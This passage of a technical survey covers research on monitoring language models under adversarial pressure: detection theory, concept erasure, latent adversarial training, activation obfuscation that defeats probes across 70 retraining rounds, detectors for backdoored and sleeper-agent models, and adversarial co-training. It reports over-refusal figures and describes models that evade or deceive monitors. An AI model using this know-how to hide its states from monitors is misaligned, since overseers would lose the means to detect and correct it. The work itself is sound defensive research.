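The best robust accuracy has since risen to about 75%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% with more computing power and better synthetic training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.28% by removing small variations around the mean of each internal feature in an adversarially trained network. That was still the top CIFAR-10 result for alterations of this size when Bunzel surveyed 186 robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026). The newer figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so they are not strictly comparable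 with the 2017 figure.

After years of work on defenses, an attacker limited to barely visible changes still succeeds on about a quarter of the images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that robust accuracy levels off below 100% however much computing power goes into training, and that people also misclassify many of the altered images that defeat the best network. In those cases the attacker has arguably changed what the picture shows rather than fooled the network.

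Robustness also lowers accuracy. The record network gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, 5.9 percentage points less than the best ordinary one. Across the 98 models Bunzel examined in this category, the average gap was 12.0 points, or 7.6 when he compared each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. A monitor hardened in the same way might raise more false alarms on harmless traffic, which an operator can tolerate even less than the loss of a few points of accuracy.

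### Why detecting an attack is not much easier

A detector only has to notice that someone has tampered with a picture, which looks easier than recognizing what the picture shows. Many early detectors did well against attacks designed without them in mind, but failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still describes the existing methods as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely bypass, and proposes a theoretical guarantee in their place.

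Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a reason to expect these failures. Take a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. Suppose that it labels the original image x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every input within a distance ε of x. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that has to commit to a label:

1. Run the detector, and if it gives a label, use that label.
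2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result, the search will still find an accepted input, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so its label must be correct. A detector that is robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. A similar argument works in the other direction. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

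The search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network, so nobody can use the construction to build a practical classifier. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. If he is right, an impressive detector should be as surprising as an impressive classifier.

He used this as a plausibility check on 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that distance. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. By contrast, for methods with mathematically certified robustness, a detector's 37% robust accuracy at one distance closely matched a classifier's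 39% at half that distance.

The theorem requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks such as stickers placed on part of an image. It is also only loosely relevant to text, because although the number of edited words would qualify as a distance, an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. A monitor for harmful requests also already has the harder task, since it has to detect the request itself and not just signs of tampering. The theorem does cast doubt on fixing a breakable monitor by adding a second detector that looks for attacks on the first.

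### Gradient reversal and a retrained eavesdropper

The closest precedent for a monitored model that learns to change its own activations comes from work on hiding information inside networks.

The basic tool is the gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced so that a classifier trained on one set of images would work on another. The aim was to learn features that do not reveal which set an image came from. An encoder turns the image into a vector, one classifier uses the vector for the main task, and another classifier, the adversary, uses it to guess the source. Normally, training the adversary would also push the encoder to make the source easier to read. The reversal layer sits between them and prevents this. In the forward direction it passes the vector on unchanged, and in the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by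 −λ. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) writes the case λ = 1 as a pair of deliberately incompatible equations:

R(x) = x,  dR/dx = −I

A single backward pass improves the adversary and makes the encoder's representations harder for it to read. The encoder in effect minimizes the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. This trained the encoder directly against a probe that was also being updated, years before anyone applied the approach to a language model's honesty.

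An evader has to reduce the monitor to chance, not make it as wrong as possible. Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, noted that an eavesdropper who gets every bit of a secret message wrong can get every bit right by flipping its answers. Likewise, a monitor with an AUROC of 0 is as informative as one with an AUROC of 1, because its scores can be reversed.

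Abadi and Andersen trained three networks together. Alice receives a 16-bit message and a 16-bit secret key and outputs 16 numbers. Bob receives these numbers and the key, and has to reconstruct the message. Eve, the eavesdropper, receives only the numbers. Alice and Bob minimize

Bob's error + ((8 − Eve's error) / 8)²

with the errors counted in bits, so the second term is zero when Eve gets exactly half of the message wrong. Eve plays the part of the monitor, and Alice and Bob together are an evader with a task to perform. They took turns, with two batches of training for Eve to every one for Alice and Bob. In one successful run, Eve at first learned to read the messages along with Bob. Around step 10,000 Alice and Bob began to shut Eve out, and by step 15,000 they had essentially reached their goals.

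In an early example of what is now the refit test, Abadi and Andersen then fixed Alice and Bob, reset Eve and trained it from scratch five times, for up to 250,000 steps each. Of 20 runs, 14 had seemed successful, with Bob getting at most 0.05 bits wrong and Eve more than 7.3. For each of these 14 pairs, the best of the five retrained Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with an average of 6.1, so it always recovered more of the message than the original Eve. In the worst case it got about 71% of the bits right, where guessing gives 50%. Ten of the 14 pairs still kept Eve above six wrong bits, the threshold for success that Abadi and Andersen had set and described as somewhat arbitrary.

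In another version, Alice had only a public key. Most runs failed to give a robust result. Often training appeared to succeed, but the retrained Eve could then decrypt the messages nearly as well as Bob.

### An attribute that survived adversarial training

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran the same kind of check on a more practical problem: how to build text classifiers that ignore the author's race, gender or age, as a fair hiring or lending system should. They used tweets and inferred race from dialect and location. A small recurrent network encoded each tweet as a vector. One classifier was trained to predict the tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, from the vector, while an adversary behind a gradient reversal layer was trained to predict the attribute. The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50%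 accuracy.

Judged by the adversary, the method worked. Its accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. On the sentiment task it stood at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze that encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

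| Main task | Hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | Fresh classifier, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the leak, measured as accuracy above 50%, by 59% in the first row, but by only 39% in the second, 16% for gender and 22% for age. The adversary was close to chance in all four cases, so its score did not show which encoders had lost the most information.

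Fresh classifiers could recover the attributes even from the tweets used in the adversarial training, so poor generalization does not explain the gap. On completely new tweets, the figure for race and sentiment rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The adversary's size does not explain the gap either, at least in the original comparison, because the classifier that succeeded had the same design. One likely cause is that the adversary was always slightly out of date, since the encoder changed after each of the adversary's updates. The fresh classifier could train for as long as it needed on vectors that stayed the same. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary every few passes and giving it a head start, and neither helped. They found that leaks were more common in tweets with rare words, which the encoder had seldom seen in training.

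Stronger adversaries reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in the race and sentiment experiment to 54.8%, but two adversaries reduced leakage less than one did, and with ten the model could not learn the main task. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some cases and hurt in others. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" without checking it against a separately trained attacker.

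An adversary that does no better than chance at the end of training has failed against one particular encoder, and the information it was trained to detect may still be there. This was a problem for Elazar and Goldberg, who wanted to remove the attribute. A developer who has trained a model against a deception probe would want the deception to still be readable, but finding that a new probe can read it helps only if the developer replaces the old probe with the new one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeated the test on language models trained against probes.

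### Removing a property from the reach of linear probes

After the failures of adversarial removal, some researchers turned to methods with a mathematical guarantee. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property and takes the direction ŵ of its weights, scaled to length 1. It then removes that direction from every vector h:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

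A new classifier can often still tell the vectors apart when the old one no longer can, so the method trains one on h′, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear classifier beats chance.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example of why one round of removal may not be enough. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe can no longer read y, but a refitted one can read it perfectly from the second coordinate.

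Jiang found the same thing in trained networks. He used small models that had to track simple states, such as how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. After he removed a probe's direction, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every configuration he checked. In one case, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In a larger set of trained models, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its starting value in 58 of 60. A model that evades a frozen linear probe may likewise leave the information readable elsewhere.

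Hiding a property from all linear probes did serious damage. When Jiang removed the whole set of directions found by iterative projection, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. But the hidden property in these tests was the answer that the model had to give. A model might rely much less on its record of having lied, and could then lose that record with less damage.

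Repeated projection was an inefficient way to find the directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of it with a single projection that removed the direction between the two class averages. The single projection hid the property from linear classifiers about equally well and disturbed the rest of the space less. In Jiang's example, the averages differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction turns (y, y) into (0, 0) in one step.

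*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages matter so much. If the average of the vector x is the same for every class, no linear predictor b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores x. This holds for any loss that is convex in the predictor's output, such as the one logistic regression minimizes.

The proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average output. Since the predictor is linear, its average output over a class is its output at the class's average vector. If all the classes share that vector, they also share an average output, so the predictor can't do better than a constant one that always gives that output. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss, the class averages must be equal.

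LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, finds the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a two-way label such as honest or deceptive, this removes a single direction. LEACE needs no adversary or training. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an earlier method, R-LACE, as a contest between a linear predictor that recovers a property and a projection of limited rank that hides it. An evader that can edit the vectors freely can therefore defeat linear predictors with a known formula.

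But a linear predictor that cannot reduce its loss may still be useful. One example has four equally likely points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where a point is "bad" if its two coordinates have the same sign. Both classes average to (0, 0), so the theorem applies, and LEACE would leave the points unchanged. The best constant predictor assigns each point a probability of 1/2 and has a logistic loss of log 2, or 0.693.

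The theorem limits the loss, but it does not limit accuracy in the same way. For example, the linear score x + y − 1 is 1 for (1, 1), −1 for the two good points and −3 for (−1, −1). If we call a point bad when its score is positive, three of the four answers are correct. Each correct answer has a loss of 0.313 and the wrong one has a loss of 3.049. The theorem still holds, because the average loss is 0.997, which is worse than the constant's 0.693.

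Used as a monitor, the rule flags half of the bad points and none of the good ones, a true positive rate of 50% at a false positive rate of zero. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because one bad point scores above both good ones and the other scores below both. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two coordinates classifies every point correctly.

The AUROC is 0.5 here because of symmetry. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages alone do not guarantee this. Suppose all good cases score 0, while three quarters of the bad ones score 1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are zero, but a random bad case scores higher than a random good one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

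Later work has extended linear erasure. SPLINCE removes a property while preserving the vectors' covariance with the main task's label. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a direction from a generative model's activations, a common way to delete a concept, is a special case of LEACE when the activations are standardized. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier in iterative projection with a neural network and uses its gradients to remove information that linear methods miss. None of this work has solved the removal of nonlinearly encoded information, which Jiang lists as an open problem.

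On the four points, a refit test with logistic regression would miss the property, because the new probe's weights would be zero apart from noise in the sample. A small neural network could still find it. If both failed, the developer would know only that those kinds of probe couldn't find the property with the amount of data available.

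## Retraining activation monitors against attackers, 2019–2026

Adversarial training can only teach a network about inputs that a person or algorithm manages to construct. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) took up an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for protecting a model against the remaining inputs. Later researchers trained models on altered activations instead of altered inputs. From 2024, others tested how well monitors and models trained in these ways withstand an attacker who adapts.

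### Bad behaviour that no test input reveals

Hubinger wanted a guarantee that a model would always behave *acceptably*. This is a weaker demand than performing well because it allows honest mistakes, though it rules out deceiving the user. The obvious approach is to penalize unacceptable behaviour whenever it appears in training, then trust a model that shows none.

How much a clean record proves depends on its length. Suppose the model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, that every value of p seems equally likely at the start, and that all m training steps turn out to be acceptable. The chance of at least one unacceptable step among the next n is then

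1 − (m + 1) ∫₀¹ p^(m+n) dp = n / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean steps, the risk is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million.

A model that misbehaves at random can hardly improve on these odds. Its chance of getting through training with a clean record and then misbehaving at least once is p^m(1 − p^n), which is highest when p^n = m/(m + n). Its chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment is then n/(m + n), almost the same as before.

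Both calculations assume that training and deployment look alike to the model. A model could do far more damage by misbehaving only under a condition that never occurs in training. Hubinger cites Christiano's example of an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored as of 2019. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them to write the test input.

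Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe such an input instead of writing it. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input and penalizes the model by

max over α of P(α) · P(bad | α),

where P(α) is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description α, and P(bad | α) is the probability that the model then behaves unacceptably. Each product is the probability that both things happen, so it cannot exceed the overall probability of bad behaviour. If there is a 1% chance that the factors turn up, and the model would certainly misbehave if they did, the penalty is at least 0.01.

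The hard part is estimating P(bad | α) without an input to run the model on. The overseer has to look inside the model with tools that the model cannot fool. An activation monitor is an obvious candidate, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the monitor resists evasion.

Hubinger also planned to use an enhanced version of the model as its own overseer, so a bad model might approve itself. One remedy he suggested was to have an older, trusted snapshot judge the model instead. It would run a binary search through the later snapshots to find where the bad behaviour began, and training would restart from just before that point. With 1,000 snapshots, the search would take about ten checks.

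### Training on altered activations

A change to a model's activations can stand in for an unknown input that would put the model in the same state. The match is imperfect, because some altered states may not correspond to any possible text, and the alterations may never reach the states that some dangerous texts produce.

Latent adversarial training puts this into practice. Call the part of the model below some layer f and the part above it g, both with weights θ. An adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations in between, and the model learns to give the desired output y anyway:

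min_θ Σ L( g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y )

In the earlier, untargeted version, the adversary looks for the δ that makes the loss on y as high as possible. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a more specific goal. Their adversary looks for the δ that makes a particular undesirable output ỹ most likely:

min_δ L( g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), ỹ ),  with the length of δ at most ε

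The limit ε matters because a large enough perturbation could make almost any model output almost anything. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and only at prompt tokens. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, they mixed in normal training or added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's.

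The first tests of the method used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Six kinds of attack succeeded against the original Llama 3 8B between 8.6% and 48.8% of the time. Ordinary refusal training lowered that range to 0–14.3%, and adding latent adversarial training lowered it to 0–6.8%. Accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2 7B, the method matched or beat a leading form of adversarial training on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

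Part of the improvement comes from adversarial training on the input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), which the method used in addition to perturbing the middle layers. On Llama 2, training on the input embeddings alone reduced the attack success rates to 4.3% or less.

The experiment on backdoors comes closest to Hubinger's problem. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues took five such models and tried to remove the harmful behaviour without knowing the trigger. In one model, answers to triggered prompts had an average safety score of −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised it to −8.7, and the same training while an adversary perturbed the model's activations raised it to 2.7. The adversary didn't need the trigger because it could push the activations directly towards the harmful behaviour. The method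 does require a rough idea of what that behaviour is, which a developer worried about a deceptive model may not have.

A third experiment suggests that latent adversarial training suppresses knowledge more than it removes it. After training models to forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, the researchers retrained them for up to 20 steps on the same two examples. This closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model after ordinary unlearning, and 59.9% after unlearning with latent adversarial training. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the data, layers and perturbation size.

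### Seventy rounds of retraining

Latent adversarial training changes the model's behaviour, so a developer who already has a monitor may prefer to retrain only the monitor.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers who optimize against a fixed activation monitor can often cut its detection rate from 100% to zero and still get harmful answers. Monitors did much better against attacks designed without them in mind. Probes that used logistic regression or a small neural network usually caught at least 90% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, even though they had seen none in training. Detectors for altered images had already shown the same contrast. Monitors on a model that had undergone latent adversarial training could still miss harmful answers under attack.

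Bailey and colleagues then alternated between attacking the monitor and retraining it on all the attacks so far. Each retrained monitor caught every earlier attack, but new attacks kept succeeding for more than 70 rounds.

This rules out a cycle in which the monitor forgets old attacks as it learns new ones. The monitor still detected old attacks but remained breakable by new ones, so in the round-by-round table, the entries below the diagonal would be close to 100% and those on the diagonal close to zero. Retraining could still have made the monitor more useful if each new attack had taken more effort than the last, but Bailey and colleagues saw no clear sign that the defender was improving.

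The researchers tried two monitor designs, a small neural network and an ensemble of linear probes. In the later rounds, attacks on the ensemble got harmful answers only about half the time. The researchers suspected that this was because the attacks' optimization was failing at random, not because the ensemble was fundamentally stronger.

Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the contest might still settle eventually. Seventy rounds may be too few for a space this large. Each layer of Llama 3 8B, the model they used, represents a token with 4,096 numbers. If harmful states could differ from harmless ones in any direction, and the monitor learned one new direction per round, covering a single layer would take 4,096 rounds, nearly 60 times as many as they ran. A monitor could need fewer rounds if it learns several directions at once, or more if harmful states also differ in ways that no single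 direction captures.

The attackers in this contest had full access to the model, which few outsiders have. Attackers who could change only the text of a prompt did less well but still weakened every probe. The 70 rounds are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a monitor behind a commercial service would likely face.

### The cost of evading, and probes that resist it better

Giving a harmful answer is easy for a language model, so it may have plenty of capacity left to do so while evading a monitor. To test evasion on a harder task, Bailey and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write database queries in SQL. The monitors were meant to detect that the model was writing SQL, and the researchers ran each query on a test database to check whether it returned the right entries.

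When evading the monitor, the model still wrote SQL, but more of it was wrong. For each of the four kinds of monitor, accuracy fell further as the monitor covered more layers, up to all 26. The drop was slightly larger for monitors that used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Those features may be closer to the ones the model needs for the task.

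For three of the four monitors, covering more layers had no statistically significant effect on the detection rate under attack, but evading the wider monitors did more damage to the query. In the earlier one-dimensional example, extra layers raise k, the penalty for moving away from the activations that suit the task best. That helps the defender only if the attacker cares about quality. It might deter someone who needs a working exploit, but would hardly affect someone who wants a rough set of instructions.

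In the conference version of the paper, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) call this loss an "obfuscation tax". They add that some probe designs are more robust than others, and that their suggestions reduce the weakness but do not remove it.

A monitor's robustness also depends on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that monitors stayed robust if they took the maximum token score or combined tokens by attention, but not if they used the mean or the median.

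Taking the maximum has a price, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1% per reply. If the tokens' scores were independent, each token could have a false positive rate of only

1 − 0.99^(1/200) ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, so the real requirement is milder, but the threshold still has to be higher for long replies than for short ones. An operator who switches from the mean to the maximum may have to give up some ordinary detection in exchange for robustness.

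### Training the model to stay readable

Bailey and colleagues also tried the opposite of retraining the monitor. They trained a probe to recognize harmful activations, froze it, and repeatedly looked for attacks that fooled it. After each search they updated the *model*, so that the frozen probe classified the attacked activations correctly again. They call this obfuscated adversarial training. In simplified form it solves

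min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ( w·h_θ(x, δ) + b, y ) ],

where h is the activation vector that results from the input x and the attack δ, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the probe's classification loss. The probe's weights w and offset b stay fixed.

This is the same nested problem that Mądry and colleagues posed for image classifiers. The model's lower layers and the probe together form the classifier, and training adjusts everything except the final step. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights per layer to adapt to new attacks, whereas the model has 8 billion. The gradient flows through the probe into the activations, as it does under direct pressure, but here it makes harmful states easier to recognize.

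The training greatly increased the computation needed for evasion. Against the ordinary model, an attack needed 256 optimization steps, about ten minutes on one GPU, to reduce detection to zero, and it got harmful answers 95% of the time. Against the retrained model, the attack took 16,384 steps, about ten hours, and its success rate was 35%. This 64-fold increase in steps is the clearest gain for a defender in any of these experiments. But ten hours on one GPU is still a small amount of computation, and Bailey and colleagues do not consider the result robust.

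A 2026 case study examined two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained in this way. Six frozen linear probes monitored each model. Training left the original weights unchanged and modified only small added matrices called adapters, so its changes were easy to isolate.

Some of these adapters write into the residual stream, and their outputs had come to align with the probes' direction. The overlap was 15 to 17 times chance in the smaller model and 31 to 33 times chance in the larger one. Removing only the part of the output in that direction lowered the probes' scores during text generation, so that part was adding a signal the probes could read. Removing it had a similar effect on harmless requests, which suggests that the adapters raise the signal in general rather than marking harm specifically.

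The adapters elsewhere in the network also affected the probes by changing the information that reached the writing layers. Most of this effect passed through the original weights, so the training had not simply installed one "harm" direction that every layer copies into the residual stream.

Without an attack, the probes flagged 95% of the harmful requests in the smaller model and all of them in the larger one, even though the models usually refused to answer. At the largest attack budget, the probes detected 0 of 60 cases in each model, while the answers remained harmful. At the smaller budgets, detection held up better in the larger model, but there was only one training run per size, so this difference could be due to chance. The experiment also lacked a matching model with ordinary adapters, so it is uncertain how many of the internal changes came from this particular kind of training.

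### Four detectors and the last move

If one detector has a blind spot, another may cover it. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, built an ensemble called SafetyNet on this principle. It has four detectors, all fitted to harmless examples only, and all watching the model's attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which harmless cases vary most, and measures how far a new case lies from the average along them.
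- An autoencoder compresses each case and reconstructs it. It has learned to do this for harmless cases, so a bad reconstruction is suspicious.
- A variational autoencoder does the same with a probabilistic compressed form.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case x is from the harmless average μ, relative to normal variation. Its square is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the harmless cases.

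SafetyNet raises an alarm if any of its detectors does. Chaudhary and Barez argue that information hidden from a linear detector must move to where a nonlinear one can detect it, and vice versa, and that any such move changes the covariances.

They tested the ensemble on backdoored models from five families. Its accuracy averaged 98.9% on the main data set, and 89.8% after the models had undergone training meant to hide the backdoor. Detailed results for two of the models, from a separate comparison, show what happened to each detector when that training made harmful and harmless attention patterns more alike in general:

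| Detector | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 27% | 4% | 19% | 96% |
| Autoencoder | 89% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Variational autoencoder | 18% | 39% | 3% | 82% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 24% | 66% | 81% | 100% |
| Any of the four | 93% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The best evidence for the ensemble comes from Llama 2, where the autoencoder lost more than half of its accuracy and the Mahalanobis distance made up for much of the loss. On Llama 3, no detector got worse and three got much better, so the training did not teach the model to evade these detectors.

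The exact figures are uncertain because the reported results conflict. The main results give an AUROC of 1 for every model, but the comparison above gives the ensemble only 0.70 to 0.78 on the same two models. A harder data set uses "sleeper agent" models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. Accuracy on it is 79% to 86% in the main results but 0% to 24% in an appendix.

The "any" voting rule also increases false alarms. On the main data set, each detector's threshold was two standard deviations above the harmless average. If harmless scores followed a normal distribution, one detector would flag 2.3% of harmless cases, and four independent detectors would flag 8.8%. On the sleeper agents, the threshold was half a standard deviation above the average, which by the same calculation gives 31% for one detector and 77% for four. The detectors are surely not independent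 and the scores may not be normal, but a rule like this could hardly meet a 1% limit on false alarms.

Chaudhary and Barez did not train an evader against all four detectors together, so their evaluation did not test one that had adapted to the final ensemble. They trained one kind of evader for general similarity, without reference to any detector, and the other against the autoencoder alone. After the second kind of training, they fitted a new autoencoder to the changed model. Their statement that no scenario defeats every detector therefore covers only the scenarios they tried.

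A developer who receives a finished model and then monitors it can realistically fit the detectors last, and SafetyNet can do this without harmful examples. But Bailey and colleagues had found that an attacker who controls a model's training can defeat several kinds of monitor at once, even when the monitors are fitted afterwards. And if harmful states have the same distribution as harmless ones, no ensemble of detectors can tell them apart, a limit that also applies to GAN discriminators. Adding detectors helps only while the evader must sacrifice something to match that distribution, as happened when the Gemma model's queries began to return the wrong entries.

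## Training attackers and defenders together in language models, 2024–2026

The contest can also be played in text, with one language model writing attacks or misleading answers and another trying to withstand or detect them. These systems judge text rather than activations, but they are the largest tests so far of GAN-style co-training in language models. They also show problems that a developer could run into when repeatedly retraining a probe.

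### Prover–verifier games

Anil and colleagues had found in small experiments that a detector can benefit from moving first if its opponent can choose to be honest. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions under instructions to be either helpful or sneaky, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores them for correctness. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

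Each round begins with the verifier. It trains on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct. It learns by comparing a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, minimizing

−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)),

where V is the verifier's score and σ is the logistic function, plus a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero. The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's training data change.

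The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that were always sneaky, using three different reward rules, and counted the steps each one needed to find an exploit. After the first round, none of the three succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute, but two kept finding exploits until round 4 against verifiers with a thousandth. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones. The trend may look a little cleaner than it would in a new experiment, because the researchers chose the mix of old and new solutions partly by whether robustness rose over the rounds.

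People also checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had at most 45 seconds per solution. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. A prover trained only for correctness solved more problems, but people struggled to follow its solutions. In a pilot study, ten contractors seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the result.

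The method failed when the verifier was too small or too large. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better training settings might have fixed either problem.

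Under a different reward rule, which gave being wrong priority over being convincing, the sneaky prover soon developed a recognizable style. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to detect this style instead of the errors. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed then *fell* between rounds 1 and 3. Some lie-detection probes had failed similarly, by detecting whether a reply followed instructions instead of whether it was true.

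### Self-play and the option of refusing

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used co-training to make models refuse harmful requests. The same model rewrites a request as the attacker and answers the rewritten version as the defender, and a separate judge model scores the result. Half of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those.

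Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. In the idealized game, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score at equilibrium must be −1. But the defender could average at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

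At equilibrium, this defender wins because it always has a safe response available, unlike the detector in a GAN, which can only guess. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the judge model rates the response as safe.

In practice, the defender cannot refuse everything, because it would lose points on harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat this as a constraint on the defender and argue that the theorem still applies. But the proof then needs a different fallback, a defender that refuses every dangerous prompt and still answers the harmless ones, which is most of what training is supposed to achieve. The proof also changes one player while holding the other fixed, which is impossible when both share the same weights.

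The measured gains are still substantial. Across four models that had already received ordinary safety training, the average relative improvement on nine safety measures was between 33% and 45%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a standard test set, before self-play and 37.2% afterwards. A version trained on fixed attacks instead, with the same additional fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 50.5%.

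Over-refusal hardly increased. The same model answered 96.9% of harmless requests written to look harmful, down from 99.2%. Latent adversarial training caused far more over-refusal when Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. It almost eliminated harmful answers, but compliance with harmless requests, measured on a different test, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### Taking turns with GRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained a separate attacker and defender at Microsoft. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

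advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a defender gives seven safe answers with a reward of 1 and one unsafe answer with a reward of 0, the safe ones each get an advantage of 0.38 and the unsafe one gets −2.65. If all eight are safe, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing. The defender therefore learns little from a weak attacker, so Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker alone before starting the contest.

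The two models then alternated, with ten training steps for the attacker followed by ten for the defender, for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's requests were attacks and half were harmless. Its objective was to maximize

E_attacks[1 − A] + E_harmless[H],

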